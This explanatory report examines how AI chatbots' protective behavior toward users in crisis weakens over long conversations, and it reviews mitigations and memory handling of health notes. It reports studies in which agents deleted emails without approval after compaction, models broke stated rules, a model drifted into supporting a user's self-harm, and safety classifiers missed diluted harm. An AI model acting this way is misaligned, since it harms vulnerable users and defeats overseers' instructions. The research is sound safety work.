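Many mental-health benchmarks stop long before the conversations in the Raine or Brooks cases would have become dangerous. VERA-MH, an open-source safety evaluation, and a benchmark from the company mpathic run for about 10 to 15 turns. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a 12-turn benchmark in which the user begins to form delusional ideas in turns 4 to 6 and holds them firmly, with growing grandiosity, by turns 7 to 9. In the cases that inspired such tests, this progression could take weeks.

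Short tests can catch a model that yields quickly to a persistent user. Most of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured would show up within six replies. But a slow decline is very hard to detect in a short test. If the rate at which GPT-5.4 discourages harm falls by four percentage points per hundred messages, as Moore and colleagues estimated, a 15-message test would show a loss of 0.6 points, far too little to separate from noise. Over 350 messages, the loss would be 14 points.

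A short test can also rank models wrongly, because the message that prompts a model to become careful may come after the test ends. If Sterna and colleagues had stopped after 15 days, Claude Opus 4.1, which changed almost overnight on day 21, would have looked the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which never changed.

Repeating the user's messages to lengthen the transcript would not fix this, because it would test resistance to nagging, as Salmani and Lewis did. A night like Ines's contains one disclosure, a long stretch of harmless talk and then a request that is dangerous only because of the disclosure. None of these studies varied the length of the harmless stretch while keeping the disclosure and the request the same.

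Even the longer tests are much shorter than the worst cases. Nicholls and colleagues used a conversation history of roughly 22,000 words, while Brooks's chats ran to more than a million. Compaction and stored memory matter at that scale, and Moore and colleagues left both out of their test.

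## Why protective behavior weakens as a conversation grows

A long conversation contains more text, more of the assistant's own replies and often more emotion than a short one, and the app may have cut or summarized its opening. Any of these differences could weaken protective behavior, and each would need a different fix. Researchers have tested most of them separately, though usually with office tasks or passages of harmful text rather than with a user in crisis.

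### Dilution

Dilution means that a warning sign makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows. If a user's disclosure takes up 100 tokens, it is 5% of what the model reads before its next reply when the conversation is 2,000 tokens long, and 0.1% when the conversation is 100,000 tokens long.

The share matters because, for each word it produces, a language model distributes a fixed amount of weight, called attention, over everything in the context window. Models learn to put more weight on relevant passages, so when a disclosure's share falls fifty-fold, the attention it receives does not fall fifty-fold. But every new turn competes with it for attention. Li and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this competition is why models drift from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

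In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested dilution on 15 safety classifiers. They placed a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the harmful passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on harmless text fell by only about one point, so added length mainly made them label more harmful text as safe.

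In a control version, the researchers filled the space with copies of the harmful passage, so the text got longer but the harmful share stayed the same. Detection fell from 85% to 67.5%, a loss of about 18 points, compared with 51 points with the Wikipedia filler. This suggests that dilution causes most of the decline and length a smaller part.

Chen and colleagues also found that, in six of the classifiers, attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level as the text grew 128 times longer. When they deleted everything except the passage, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%, but when they kept an equal amount of random filler instead, it fell to 24%.

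Some classifiers declined much more than others. WildGuard went from catching 86% of unsafe text to almost none, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard went from 84% to 69%, so a large decline isn't inevitable. Llama Guard 4, which Salmani and Lewis used as their judge, fell from 55.5% to 7.3%. If that weakness affected their results, the actual decline would be larger than the one they measured, because the classifier errs by labeling unsafe text as safe.

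These findings apply directly to the classifier behind a crisis banner if the developer has it read long stretches of conversation at once. They apply less directly to the chat model, although chat models also rely on attention. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* reports that Anthropic researchers found even leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the action came late in a long interaction. However, the small models that Neergaard and colleagues tested became more accurate after up to 21 turns of filler.

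### A rule that is still in the text

*LongGuard* tested whether classifiers could recognize content that is harmful in itself. Ines's question about a medicine looks harmless unless the model connects it with what she wrote two hundred turns earlier. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a file system.

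In a test by Shen and colleagues, a user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, for example to clean up an inbox but ask before deleting anything. After some harmless, unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task. The researchers varied the length of that conversation and whether the user repeated the rule at the end. They ran 103 scenarios five times in each of the four versions.

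| GPT-5.5: tasks completed in breach of the rule | Rule repeated | Rule not repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

Protective behavior weakened here only when the conversation was long and the model also had to look back for the rule. Shen and colleagues call a case GHOST when, after a long history, the model completes the task safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. This happened with GPT-5.5 in 11.5% of matched pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Across seven models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

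The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, spread over 56 to 160 turns. That fits easily in the context window of a model like GPT-5.5, so the model had the rule available but failed to apply it.

It is unclear whether a disclosure would influence the model's later behavior more or less reliably than a rule. "Ask before deleting" specifies exactly what to do later, but after "I would rather not wake up tomorrow", the model has to infer that a question about a dose has become dangerous. However, developers train models to respond to signs of suicide, and they can't train for one user's inbox rule.

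The same paper proves that a fixed risk of failure at every opportunity eventually makes a failure almost certain, even if the model never weakens. This also applied to Cheng and colleagues' test. Shen and colleagues point out that the risk accumulates with the number of risky opportunities, not the number of turns. A user who keeps pressing for something dangerous creates many of these opportunities, but Ines creates only one, so accumulated risk can't explain a bad answer to her.

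### The assistant's own replies

Models tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. This makes prefilling tests hard, and in ordinary chats it can also carry a mistake or a tone into later replies.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this goes wrong in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the users' messages in 150 real ChatGPT conversations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them for problems carried over from earlier replies. It found such problems in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) and in 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had corrected it or asked for something different.

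To check whether length was responsible, they took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced every earlier assistant reply with unrelated text of the same length, leaving the users' messages unchanged. When GPT-5.2 answered again, all 96 problems had disappeared. This is good evidence that the content of the replies mattered, but the perfect result is partly to be expected, because a model cannot carry over a mistake from a reply that has been removed, and some of the problems might have gone away on any second attempt. In one rerun, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text", which suggests that it treats any text in the assistant's turns as its own.

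This tendency can either weaken or sustain protective behavior. After two hundred turns of relaxed talk about rent and films, the easiest continuation is another relaxed reply. If the assistant has occasionally asked how the person is doing, the easiest continuation may be to ask again. The effect should therefore depend more on what the earlier replies were like than on how many there were. Models can also break the pattern, as the safer ones did when Nicholls and colleagues gave them a history full of bad replies.

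*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models tend to keep following rules that require an action but follow prohibitions less as a conversation grows. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while its compliance with required actions stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that a required action, such as adding a status line, leaves an example in every reply for the model to copy, while a prohibition leaves none. One required action that left no visible trace was also unreliable in two other models, although the paper does not establish why.

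On this account, an assistant could keep giving a crisis line number long after it had stopped withholding dangerous details. Moore and colleagues saw the reverse in GPT-5.4, which discouraged self-harm less as conversations grew but never assisted it. The most likely reason for the difference is that models learn to refuse to assist self-harm in training, while the prohibitions in the experiment appeared only in the text given to the model.

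### Safety training on short exchanges

Salmani and Lewis point out that most safety training uses single harmful requests and gives feedback on single replies. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice responding to a dangerous first message, but little or none using a remark from turn 30 to interpret a question at turn 230.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) compares the two kinds of training in models that handle images as well as text. Models trained on single exchanges looked very safe on isolated questions, but their safety fell by more than 40% in multi-turn tests. Models trained on simulated multi-turn conversations did well on both and scored best on the isolated questions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience at OpenAI with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions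 over long runs, and training for this ability produced a model that stayed aligned for longer.

Both results suggest that developers can reduce the decline, but they don't show what the extra training corrected. It may have taught the models to use old warnings, to depart from their own earlier replies, or both. Training on short conversations probably explains why the other weaknesses go uncorrected, so the explanations are compatible. A difference in this training may also partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so much better than Sonnet 4 in Sterna and colleagues' test.

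### Drift from the assistant character

Developers train a model to write as one particular character, a helpful and professional assistant. The safety habits belong to that character, so the model may lose some of them if it begins to write as someone else.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs, examined the internal activity of three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers recorded each model's activity while it played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. The recordings differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the ordinary assistant. The researchers turned this difference into a scale, which they call the assistant axis, and could place any reply on it.

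The researchers then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Emotional disclosure was among the kinds of message that caused this shift. Anthropic's example is a user who says her hands shook so badly in a pottery class that she couldn't center the clay.

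A model's position on the axis is related to how safely it behaves. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a character to play, then asked it a harmful question. The further its first, in-character reply was from the assistant end, the more often its answer to the harmful question was harmful (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant end but the demon gave more harmful replies. In a longer simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama gradually took on the role of a romantic companion and ended up supporting the user's thoughts of self-harm. When the researchers reran the conversation with the same user messages but kept the model's activity within its normal range on the axis, it no longer supported those thoughts. This is evidence that the drift caused the bad reply, but it comes from only one conversation.

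The researchers conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's most recent message. The content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. These measurements don't really support the idea, suggested by the word "drift", of a slow slide that gets worse with length. Conversations may drift because people in distress write increasingly emotional messages, each of which has its own effect.

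If so, a practical question should bring the model back, since practical questions were among the messages that kept it near the assistant end. When Ines asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, the model may answer while fully in the assistant character, because that character answers practical questions. Drift could explain why a model joined in with her despair at one in the morning, but it does not explain well why a model would give her the dose.

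Models may behave differently in much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and how they presented themselves. Compacting the conversation did not reliably undo the drift, so it does not seem to depend on the old text remaining word for word.

### Text that is no longer there

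Sometimes a warning is missing from the model's input because the app has removed it, most simply by truncating the conversation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed a standing instruction from the user, such as not to act without approval, at the start of a text of about 100,000 tokens. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none of these instructions.

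Summaries did slightly better, preserving an average of 17% of the instructions across the methods tested. Ordinary chat was the hardest setting. Even when the researchers told the summarizing model to look out for such instructions, it kept fewer than 40% of them in chat. However, each chat text was artificial, made by joining about 128 unrelated ChatGPT conversations, so an instruction from one could easily look irrelevant by the end. Instructions might survive better in a single night's conversation about one person's life.

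More instructions also survived when the original text was shorter. In one setting, about 90% survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer did as it grew. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so they had less room for each part of a longer text. In this sense, dilution can affect the model that writes the summary as well as the one that replies.

Wang and colleagues also measured how the loss affects behavior. They instructed an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Before compaction, it deleted no emails without approval in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction.

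*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of shortening the text. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was present in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without the rule, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

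Compaction mostly erases information that exists nowhere else. Across seven models, it raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6, because the models had already learned those norms in training. Rules in the system prompt were unaffected because the software preserved that part of the text. After compaction, an assistant talking to Ines would therefore still have its general training on how to treat someone who is suicidal, but it might no longer have any information showing that she is.

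### Telling the causes apart

Chen's experiment gives the clearest answer, because adding one sentence back to an otherwise identical summary restored the behavior. The *LongGuard* control distinguishes the effect of dilution from the effect of length, but only for classifiers. Huang and colleagues distinguish the effect of what earlier replies contain from the effect of their length, but they studied everyday errors, such as reused code, rather than protective behavior.

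When the warning is still in the context window, the causes are much harder to separate. The long histories in the GHOST test added both unrelated text and dozens of assistant replies about other things, and either could have led the model to overlook the rule. The size of the problem is also uncertain. GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule after 5,900 tokens in Chen's test, while its successor GLM-5.2 broke one in 8.9% of Shen and colleagues' runs after about 6,000 tokens. The two tests used different tasks and filler, and nobody has established which difference mattered.

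Researchers could test protective behavior by starting with a conversation like Ines's, which has one disclosure, a long harmless stretch and one question about a medicine. They would change one feature at a time and see whether the answer became safer.

| Change to the conversation | Causes that predict a safer answer |
|---|---|
| Shorten the harmless stretch | Dilution; the assistant's own replies |
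| Keep the length, but replace the assistant's replies with unrelated text | The assistant's own replies |
| Keep the length, but have the user repeat the disclosure halfway | Dilution |
| Keep the length, but make the talk just before the question practical instead of emotional | Drift from the assistant character |
| Compact the conversation, then put the disclosure back into the summary | Loss through compaction |

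Some of these changes need a control. A person who mentions suicide twice gives more reason for concern than one who mentions it once, so the tester would also have to try the repeated disclosure in a short conversation. A version with no disclosure would show how the model answers a stranger, and therefore whether any protection remained. Testing the effect of training on short conversations would require two copies of the same model, one trained further on long conversations, because editing the conversation doesn't change the model's training.

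The number of runs needed would depend on how often the model fails. About a hundred runs of each version would be enough to detect a gap as wide as GPT-5.5's, 1% against 12%, while telling 1% from 2% would take more than two thousand.

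## Ways to keep protection in force within one conversation

Protection can weaken while the warning sign is still in the context window, so keeping the old text is not enough. Developers also switch the chat to a different model, add instructions partway through, or display help on the screen regardless of what the model writes.

### Sending a message to a different model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router, a program that chooses which model answers each message in ChatGPT. When a conversation turns to a sensitive or emotional topic, the router can pass the message to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, or to a version of GPT-5 trained for such conversations. The router chooses again for each message, so the switch may last for only one reply.

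OpenAI soon changed which model its router chooses for users in distress. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), if someone shows signs of acute distress while using GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, the router now switches them to GPT-5 Instant, which replies faster. The switch probably improved many replies, since clinicians found far fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

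Many users objected anyway, especially those who had chosen GPT-4o. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a response from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses". Turley said that switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He did not mention a way to turn routing off. A reader commenting on the Substack version of *The Long Conversation Problem*, an essay about Claude, called the routing "forced" and argued that a company has no right to pathologize a user for a word it doesn't like.

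Asking ChatGPT "which model are you?" is also an unreliable way to find out. ChatGPT routes the question separately as a new message, so the answer may describe the model that handled the question and not the one that wrote the previous reply.

The router's main weakness is that it can miss a dangerous message that looks ordinary. It would probably catch Ines's sentence about not waking up, then return her to the default model for the talk about films. If it judges her later question about the medicine without considering the earlier messages, the default model will answer that too. Turley did not explain how much of the earlier conversation the router considers.

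### Banners and breaks

The Claude app has a crisis banner that works independently of the chat model. A classifier scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, the banner offers a chat with a trained professional, a helpline and resources for the user's country. Anthropic gets these resources from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified helplines in more than 170 countries.

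The banner can help even when the chat model has failed, but it may not improve the model's next reply. Anthropic's newer system prompts list six reminders that it may send Claude when a classifier detects something or another condition applies, and none has a name that refers to suicide or self-harm. The banner also appears to novelists writing about suicide, but this brief distraction is worth it to reach someone who describes their own despair as fiction.

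Break reminders depend only on the length of the session. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a dismissible message suggesting a break during long sessions. California's Senate Bill 243 (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

A message suggesting a break might help someone like Allan Brooks, whose conversation went on for nearly a month. It does little about a single dangerous request, and for Ines at two in the morning, a break could mean being alone. Parents of teenagers can go further by setting "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable. These can protect a teenager's sleep, but they also block access on a night when the teenager needs help.

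### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

The long conversation reminder consists of instructions that Anthropic adds to the end of a user's message in a long chat. In the prompts it published for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic explained that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". Claude should follow the reminder when it is relevant and otherwise continue normally. Putting the reminder at the end makes sense, because in Shen and colleagues' test GPT-5.5 broke a rule far less often when the user repeated the rule at the end of a long history.

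Anthropic's prompts describe the reminder without reproducing it, so its wording comes from copies that users posted. In those copies, Claude should:

- avoid encouraging self-destructive behavior such as addiction, disordered eating or harsh self-criticism, even on request;
- never open a reply by praising the user's question or idea;
- avoid emojis unless the user asks for them or has just used one;
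- avoid describing actions between asterisks unless the user asks;
- evaluate theories and claims critically, and point out flaws instead of agreeing to be polite;
- watch for signs of mania, psychosis, dissociation or loss of contact with reality, avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, and share its concerns openly;
- give honest feedback even when the user hopes to hear something else;
- keep track of whether it is in a roleplay, and break character if the user's wellbeing requires it.

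The instructions on self-destructive behavior, emojis, asterisks and mental health symptoms match the published prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 almost word for word, which supports the copies' authenticity. The instructions on praise, criticism, honest feedback and roleplay do not appear in those two prompts. If the copies are accurate, both models received new instructions partway through the chat, all pushing Claude toward more distance. This could explain a sudden change of tone better than repeating old rules would.

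None of the eight instructions refers to anything the user has written. The reminder would repeat how Claude should treat a person at risk, but it would not mention that Ines had disclosed something at turn 30.

It is also unclear when the reminder appeared. The published prompts don't specify a number of messages or tokens. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, describes it as appearing regardless of topic. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, written by people who use Claude as a companion, attributes it to either a length threshold or a classifier, and later to particular words. Users can't determine the trigger from their own chats.

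Fitzgerald mainly objects that users could read the reminder in Claude's thinking logs, the notes the model writes before it replies. He compares this to a restaurant customer overhearing the manager tell the waiter to stop being friendly and watch table 7 for signs of problems. He quotes a user whose long chats all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were.

His essay is good evidence that the reminder offended some people, but it contains no measurement of the psychological harm he alleges. He also writes that Claude is instructed to treat long engagement as suspicious, but that is not among the eight instructions. His proposed remedies also conflict, because he wants safety measures to operate invisibly but wants users to be clearly informed and to consent before any change in behavior. Hiding the reminder would spare users the insult without giving them any choice.

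Mary Vale, a co-founder of Codependent AI, writes that Claude dropped the character of her AI companion at three one morning in September 2025, when she was in a vulnerable state. Claude treated what she calls her "anchor" as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. The next morning she explained the relationship, and Claude apologized.

The apology doesn't show that the first reply was wrong, because models readily agree with users who push back. The account also names the model as Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of that month. Even if the rest is accurate, the reminder may not have been responsible, since the system prompt already contained a similar instruction about lost contact with reality. But if Claude's manner did change abruptly at that hour, the change could have hurt her whether or not Claude's concern was justified.

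Anthropic's later prompts address several of these complaints, although Anthropic does not present the changes as a response to them. Its Spanish-language page *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) contains versions from November 2025 and January 2026. Both include instructions to use a warm tone, to avoid condescending assumptions about a user's judgment, and not to treat reasonable disagreement with Claude as detachment from reality. The January version drops the remark about Claude forgetting its instructions and describes the reminder as a way to help Claude remember them.

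The reminder was still in use in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). In that prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to raise mental health concerns kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". This approach might prevent some of the arguments that Fitzgerald describes. Codependent AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had toned the reminder down after a petition. Readers can't confirm this from the published prompts, which still don't include the reminder's text.

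Another problem with adding instructions to the user's own message is that a user could type a fake reminder. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about such text and promises never to send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. Anthropic now lets developers who build their own assistants add separate system messages partway through a conversation. An Anthropic test feature makes such a message apply only to the current turn, so that repeated reminders don't pile up. Pydantic's *System Reminders*, documentation for a programming tool, describes a similar method. A reminder set to an interval of three appears in the third and sixth requests and is gone from the fourth and seventh.

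### Rules and training

Some of Claude's rules, once triggered, last until the chat ends. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found that two of these rules date from April 2026. One bans precise diet and exercise figures after a sign of disordered eating. The other says that after Claude refuses a request for child safety reasons, it should treat every later request in that chat with extreme caution.

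The equivalent rule about self-harm is less explicit. If someone mentions distress and asks about medications or tall buildings, Claude should withhold the information and address the distress. Anthropic asks for consistent care throughout the conversation but does not specify whether this rule still applies when the question comes two hundred turns after the mention of distress.

A rule that lasts for the whole chat also prolongs any mistake. If Claude misreads a runner's remark about skipping lunch, it may refuse an hour later to write her a training plan. And the rule works only if Claude follows it. In one experiment, models failed more often to follow prohibitions like this one as the conversation grew.

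Developers can train a model on long conversations, rewarding good replies late in a conversation as well as at the start. This protection needs no trigger, and users don't see a banner or a sudden block of instructions. But the resulting habits are hard to adjust for one person, and developers can train too narrowly. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* argues that a jump from 27% to 92% in desired behavior on one of OpenAI's tests looks suspiciously like training on the test.

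Training also involves a choice about tone. Caution has little downside in single messages, where Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused only 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm, about one in 1,300. The downside is larger in long conversations, because the pushback that helped Haiku 4.5 correct flattering conversations could also feel excessive to users.

| Method | Trigger | Duration | Visible to the user? | Main error |
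|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to another model | Signs of distress or a sensitive topic | Decided for each message | When the user asks | Leaves an ordinary-looking dangerous request with the default model |
| Crisis banner | Classifier detects suicide or self-harm, including in fiction | Not specified by Anthropic | Yes | Misses people whose signs the classifier does not recognize |
| Break reminder | Length of the session | Until the user dismisses it | Yes | Interrupts people who are fine |
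| Long conversation reminder | Length; possibly other conditions | At least the message it accompanies | In thinking logs, according to users | Treats very different long chats alike |
| Rule for the rest of the chat | A sign such as disordered eating | Until the chat ends | Only through changed replies | Prolongs a misreading |
| Training on long conversations | None | Until the model changes | Only through its replies | Fails in situations unlike the training |

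### Length or risk as the trigger

A trigger based only on conversation length treats an engineer who has spent three hours fixing a database the same as a person who has spent three hours explaining why she wants to die. The engineer gets a less warm assistant that watches for signs of psychosis, which does nothing for his safety. The person in crisis gets the extra care only after three hours, even if she disclosed her intentions in the first ten minutes.

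A trigger based on signs of risk would leave the engineer alone, but it works only when the classifier recognizes the signs. Suppose a million users each have one conversation and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. Suppose also that the classifier catches 76% of them in short texts and 25% in the longest, the average rates in *LongGuard*, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

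| Who gets the extra care | At risk, reached | At risk, missed | Not at risk, reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,500 | 0 | 998,500 |
| Users flagged by the classifier, short texts | 1,140 | 360 | 9,985 |
| Users flagged by the classifier, longest texts | 375 | 1,125 | 9,985 |

The classifier wrongly flags 1% of the people who don't need extra care, and it misses a quarter of those who do in short texts and three-quarters in the longest. Because so few people need extra care, about nine in ten of its alarms are false even in short texts. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, since the *LongGuard* texts were not crisis conversations and the 1% is an assumption.

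Companies have published very little about how often their deployed triggers activate by mistake. Anthropic gives one figure for a router with a different purpose, which redirects some questions on topics such as cybersecurity from its Fable models to Opus 5. It activates in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic says it sometimes catches harmless requests because the company tuned it conservatively. A distress router that activated that often would mostly reroute people who were not suicidal, though some of them might still benefit from a more careful reply.

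The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what each alarm triggers. Ten thousand unnecessary banners are a minor nuisance, but an assistant that turns cold and looks for delusions in ten thousand chats could drive people away, including some who will need help later.

Developers can reduce the misses by giving the classifier less text at a time. Chen and colleagues split long texts into chunks and adjusted the settings to the length, which improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22%. Splitting the text would not be enough in Ines's case, because the chunk containing her question about the medicine would look harmless. The software would also have to keep the flag it raised on the chunk containing her disclosure.

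Such a system could check each message as it arrives, when the disclosure still makes up most of the text the classifier reads. Once it flagged her sentence at turn 30, it could place a short note about the disclosure next to any later question about medicines, while the engineer's chat continued unchanged. It would still miss any disclosure the classifier didn't recognize, and a line of dialogue from a novel could keep a writer's chat flagged until it ended.

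## Memory notes about a user's mental health: accuracy, visibility and deletion

A crisis banner or a rule that lasts for the rest of a chat no longer helps Ines once she opens a new one. Ordinary memory can carry her disclosure into the new chat, but developers built it to save people from repeating their food preferences and project deadlines, and a note about despair goes through much the same process.

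### From a sentence to a stored note

To create a memory, a model selects information to keep from a conversation and writes a note about it, usually in its own words. The company's software stores these notes and loads some of them into the context window of a later chat. The model cannot check a note against the original conversation unless the software also supplies that conversation.

The assistants differ in what prompts them to write a memory note. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, the model took notes only during a conversation and needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that reviews past chats and records what seems useful without a request. OpenAI calls this process dreaming, and the June update made it the basis of ChatGPT's memory.

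Anthropic has moved the other way. Claude used to rebuild one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours, but since August 2026 it has written short files during the chat, one for each topic. Meta AI saves details when the user asks or when it recognizes them as relevant. Gemini has a setting that lets it draw on past chats, which was on by default when it launched in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. With the user's permission, Gemini can also draw on Gmail and Google Photos.

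Software then has to choose what to load. ChatGPT looks for earlier context only when it is likely to improve a reply. A person's emails and photos can be many times larger than even a million-token window, so Google's system selects and condenses pieces of them (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). Whether a note from March affects a reply in September therefore depends on what the software loads as well as on the note's content.

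### Saved lists and profiles

A saved list consists of separate statements. The user can read each one and delete any that are wrong, and a statement stays the same until someone or something changes it. A profile is a broader picture of the user that the system derives from past chats and keeps revising. Some assistants also search old chats directly. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said she liked Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

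Profiles are harder to inspect. ChatGPT shows users a memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. ChatGPT can also list sources below a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply. Ines could therefore find nothing about that Sunday night on her memory page and still get answers influenced by that chat.

Deletion tends to be simpler with a profile, because information drawn from a chat can disappear with the chat. Claude's older summary, which some business customers still have, works this way. The system rebuilds it every day from the existing chats, so it automatically loses information from a deleted chat. Claude's new topic files are separate from the chats. ChatGPT's saved memories have always been separate too, as *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained when OpenAI introduced them.

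| Assistant | Health information | What the user can see and change | After the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trained not to save it without a request, but it can appear in memory | Saved memories; a summary that may be incomplete; sources for some replies | A saved memory can remain |
| Claude | Not saved unless the user turns on sensitive topics | Every topic file, to read, edit or delete | The notes remain |
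| Gemini | May use it to personalize replies | A summary to read, edit or delete; saved instructions | Gemini stops using that chat to personalize replies |
| Meta AI | Not specified; some topics need an explicit request | A list of saved details to read or delete | Not specified |

### What happens to health information

OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the model is trained not to remember health details proactively, while the main memory help page warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Both can be true, because training makes a behavior less likely without ruling it out, and users can ask ChatGPT to save such details, as some will want to. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalization at OpenAI, described how ChatGPT recommended five vaccinations for a trip when a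 nurse had suggested four, basing the fifth on lab results she had uploaded earlier.

Claude's default of not saving health topics is the clearest of the four. If the user turns on the setting for sensitive topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves one, and turning the setting off removes those notes. Anthropic also describes a one-time notice that appears the first time Claude declines to save something because the topic is sensitive. If Ines had never mentioned her health before, that notice could appear right after she wrote that she would rather not wake up, which is a bad time to ask her about data settings.

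The default works only if the model recognizes that a remark is about health, and it might not recognize "can't see the point of anything", which contains no medical word. The default also covers only notes, not the chats themselves, so a subscriber who asks Claude to search past conversations could still retrieve the chat from that night.

According to guidance accompanying Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini may use sensitive information from chats to personalize replies when memory is on. But in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which describes the feature that connects Gmail and Photos, Woodward (2026), who runs the Gemini app, writes that Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about health and will discuss it if the user asks. Under both statements, Gemini could hold information about a crisis and be expected not to raise it first.

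Meta's rules are the hardest to apply to Ines. Meta tells users that Meta AI may need an explicit request before it saves details on certain topics, but doesn't name the topics. It also says Meta AI can't save details that are "unsafe in nature". A statement about suicidal thoughts might fall under either rule or neither. If Meta AI does save it, the words "Memory updated" appear after the message, and the detail is also shared with any other accounts she has linked in Meta's Accounts Center.

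### Getting rid of a note

Suppose Ines uses ChatGPT and wants to delete every record of that Sunday's conversation. Besides the saved memory and the chat, she has to check the memory summary, archived chats, her files and any connected app. To remove the worst sentence, she has to delete the whole chat, including two hours about her sister and the films they liked as children.

An easier option is the "Don't mention this again" button, which reduces later references to the information but doesn't delete the source. That may be enough for someone who only wants to avoid reminders. But ChatGPT could in principle stop mentioning her crisis and still steer her toward a less demanding job, and she would have lost the clue to why it was doing so.

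Switching off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete old chats, and ChatGPT may create new notes from them if the user turns memory on again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. Its safety summaries are separate from all these controls.

Other assistants may also keep using deleted information for a while. Meta warns that Meta AI may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, so a chat should stop influencing later replies by then. Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If the information came from an email, deleting the email may not affect Gemini until days later.

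### How notes go wrong

Google has published a list of its own system's mistakes. The examples concern shopping and travel, but the same kinds of mistakes could lead a system to record a passing mood as a lasting trait, attribute another person's crisis to the user, or keep a note that is no longer true.

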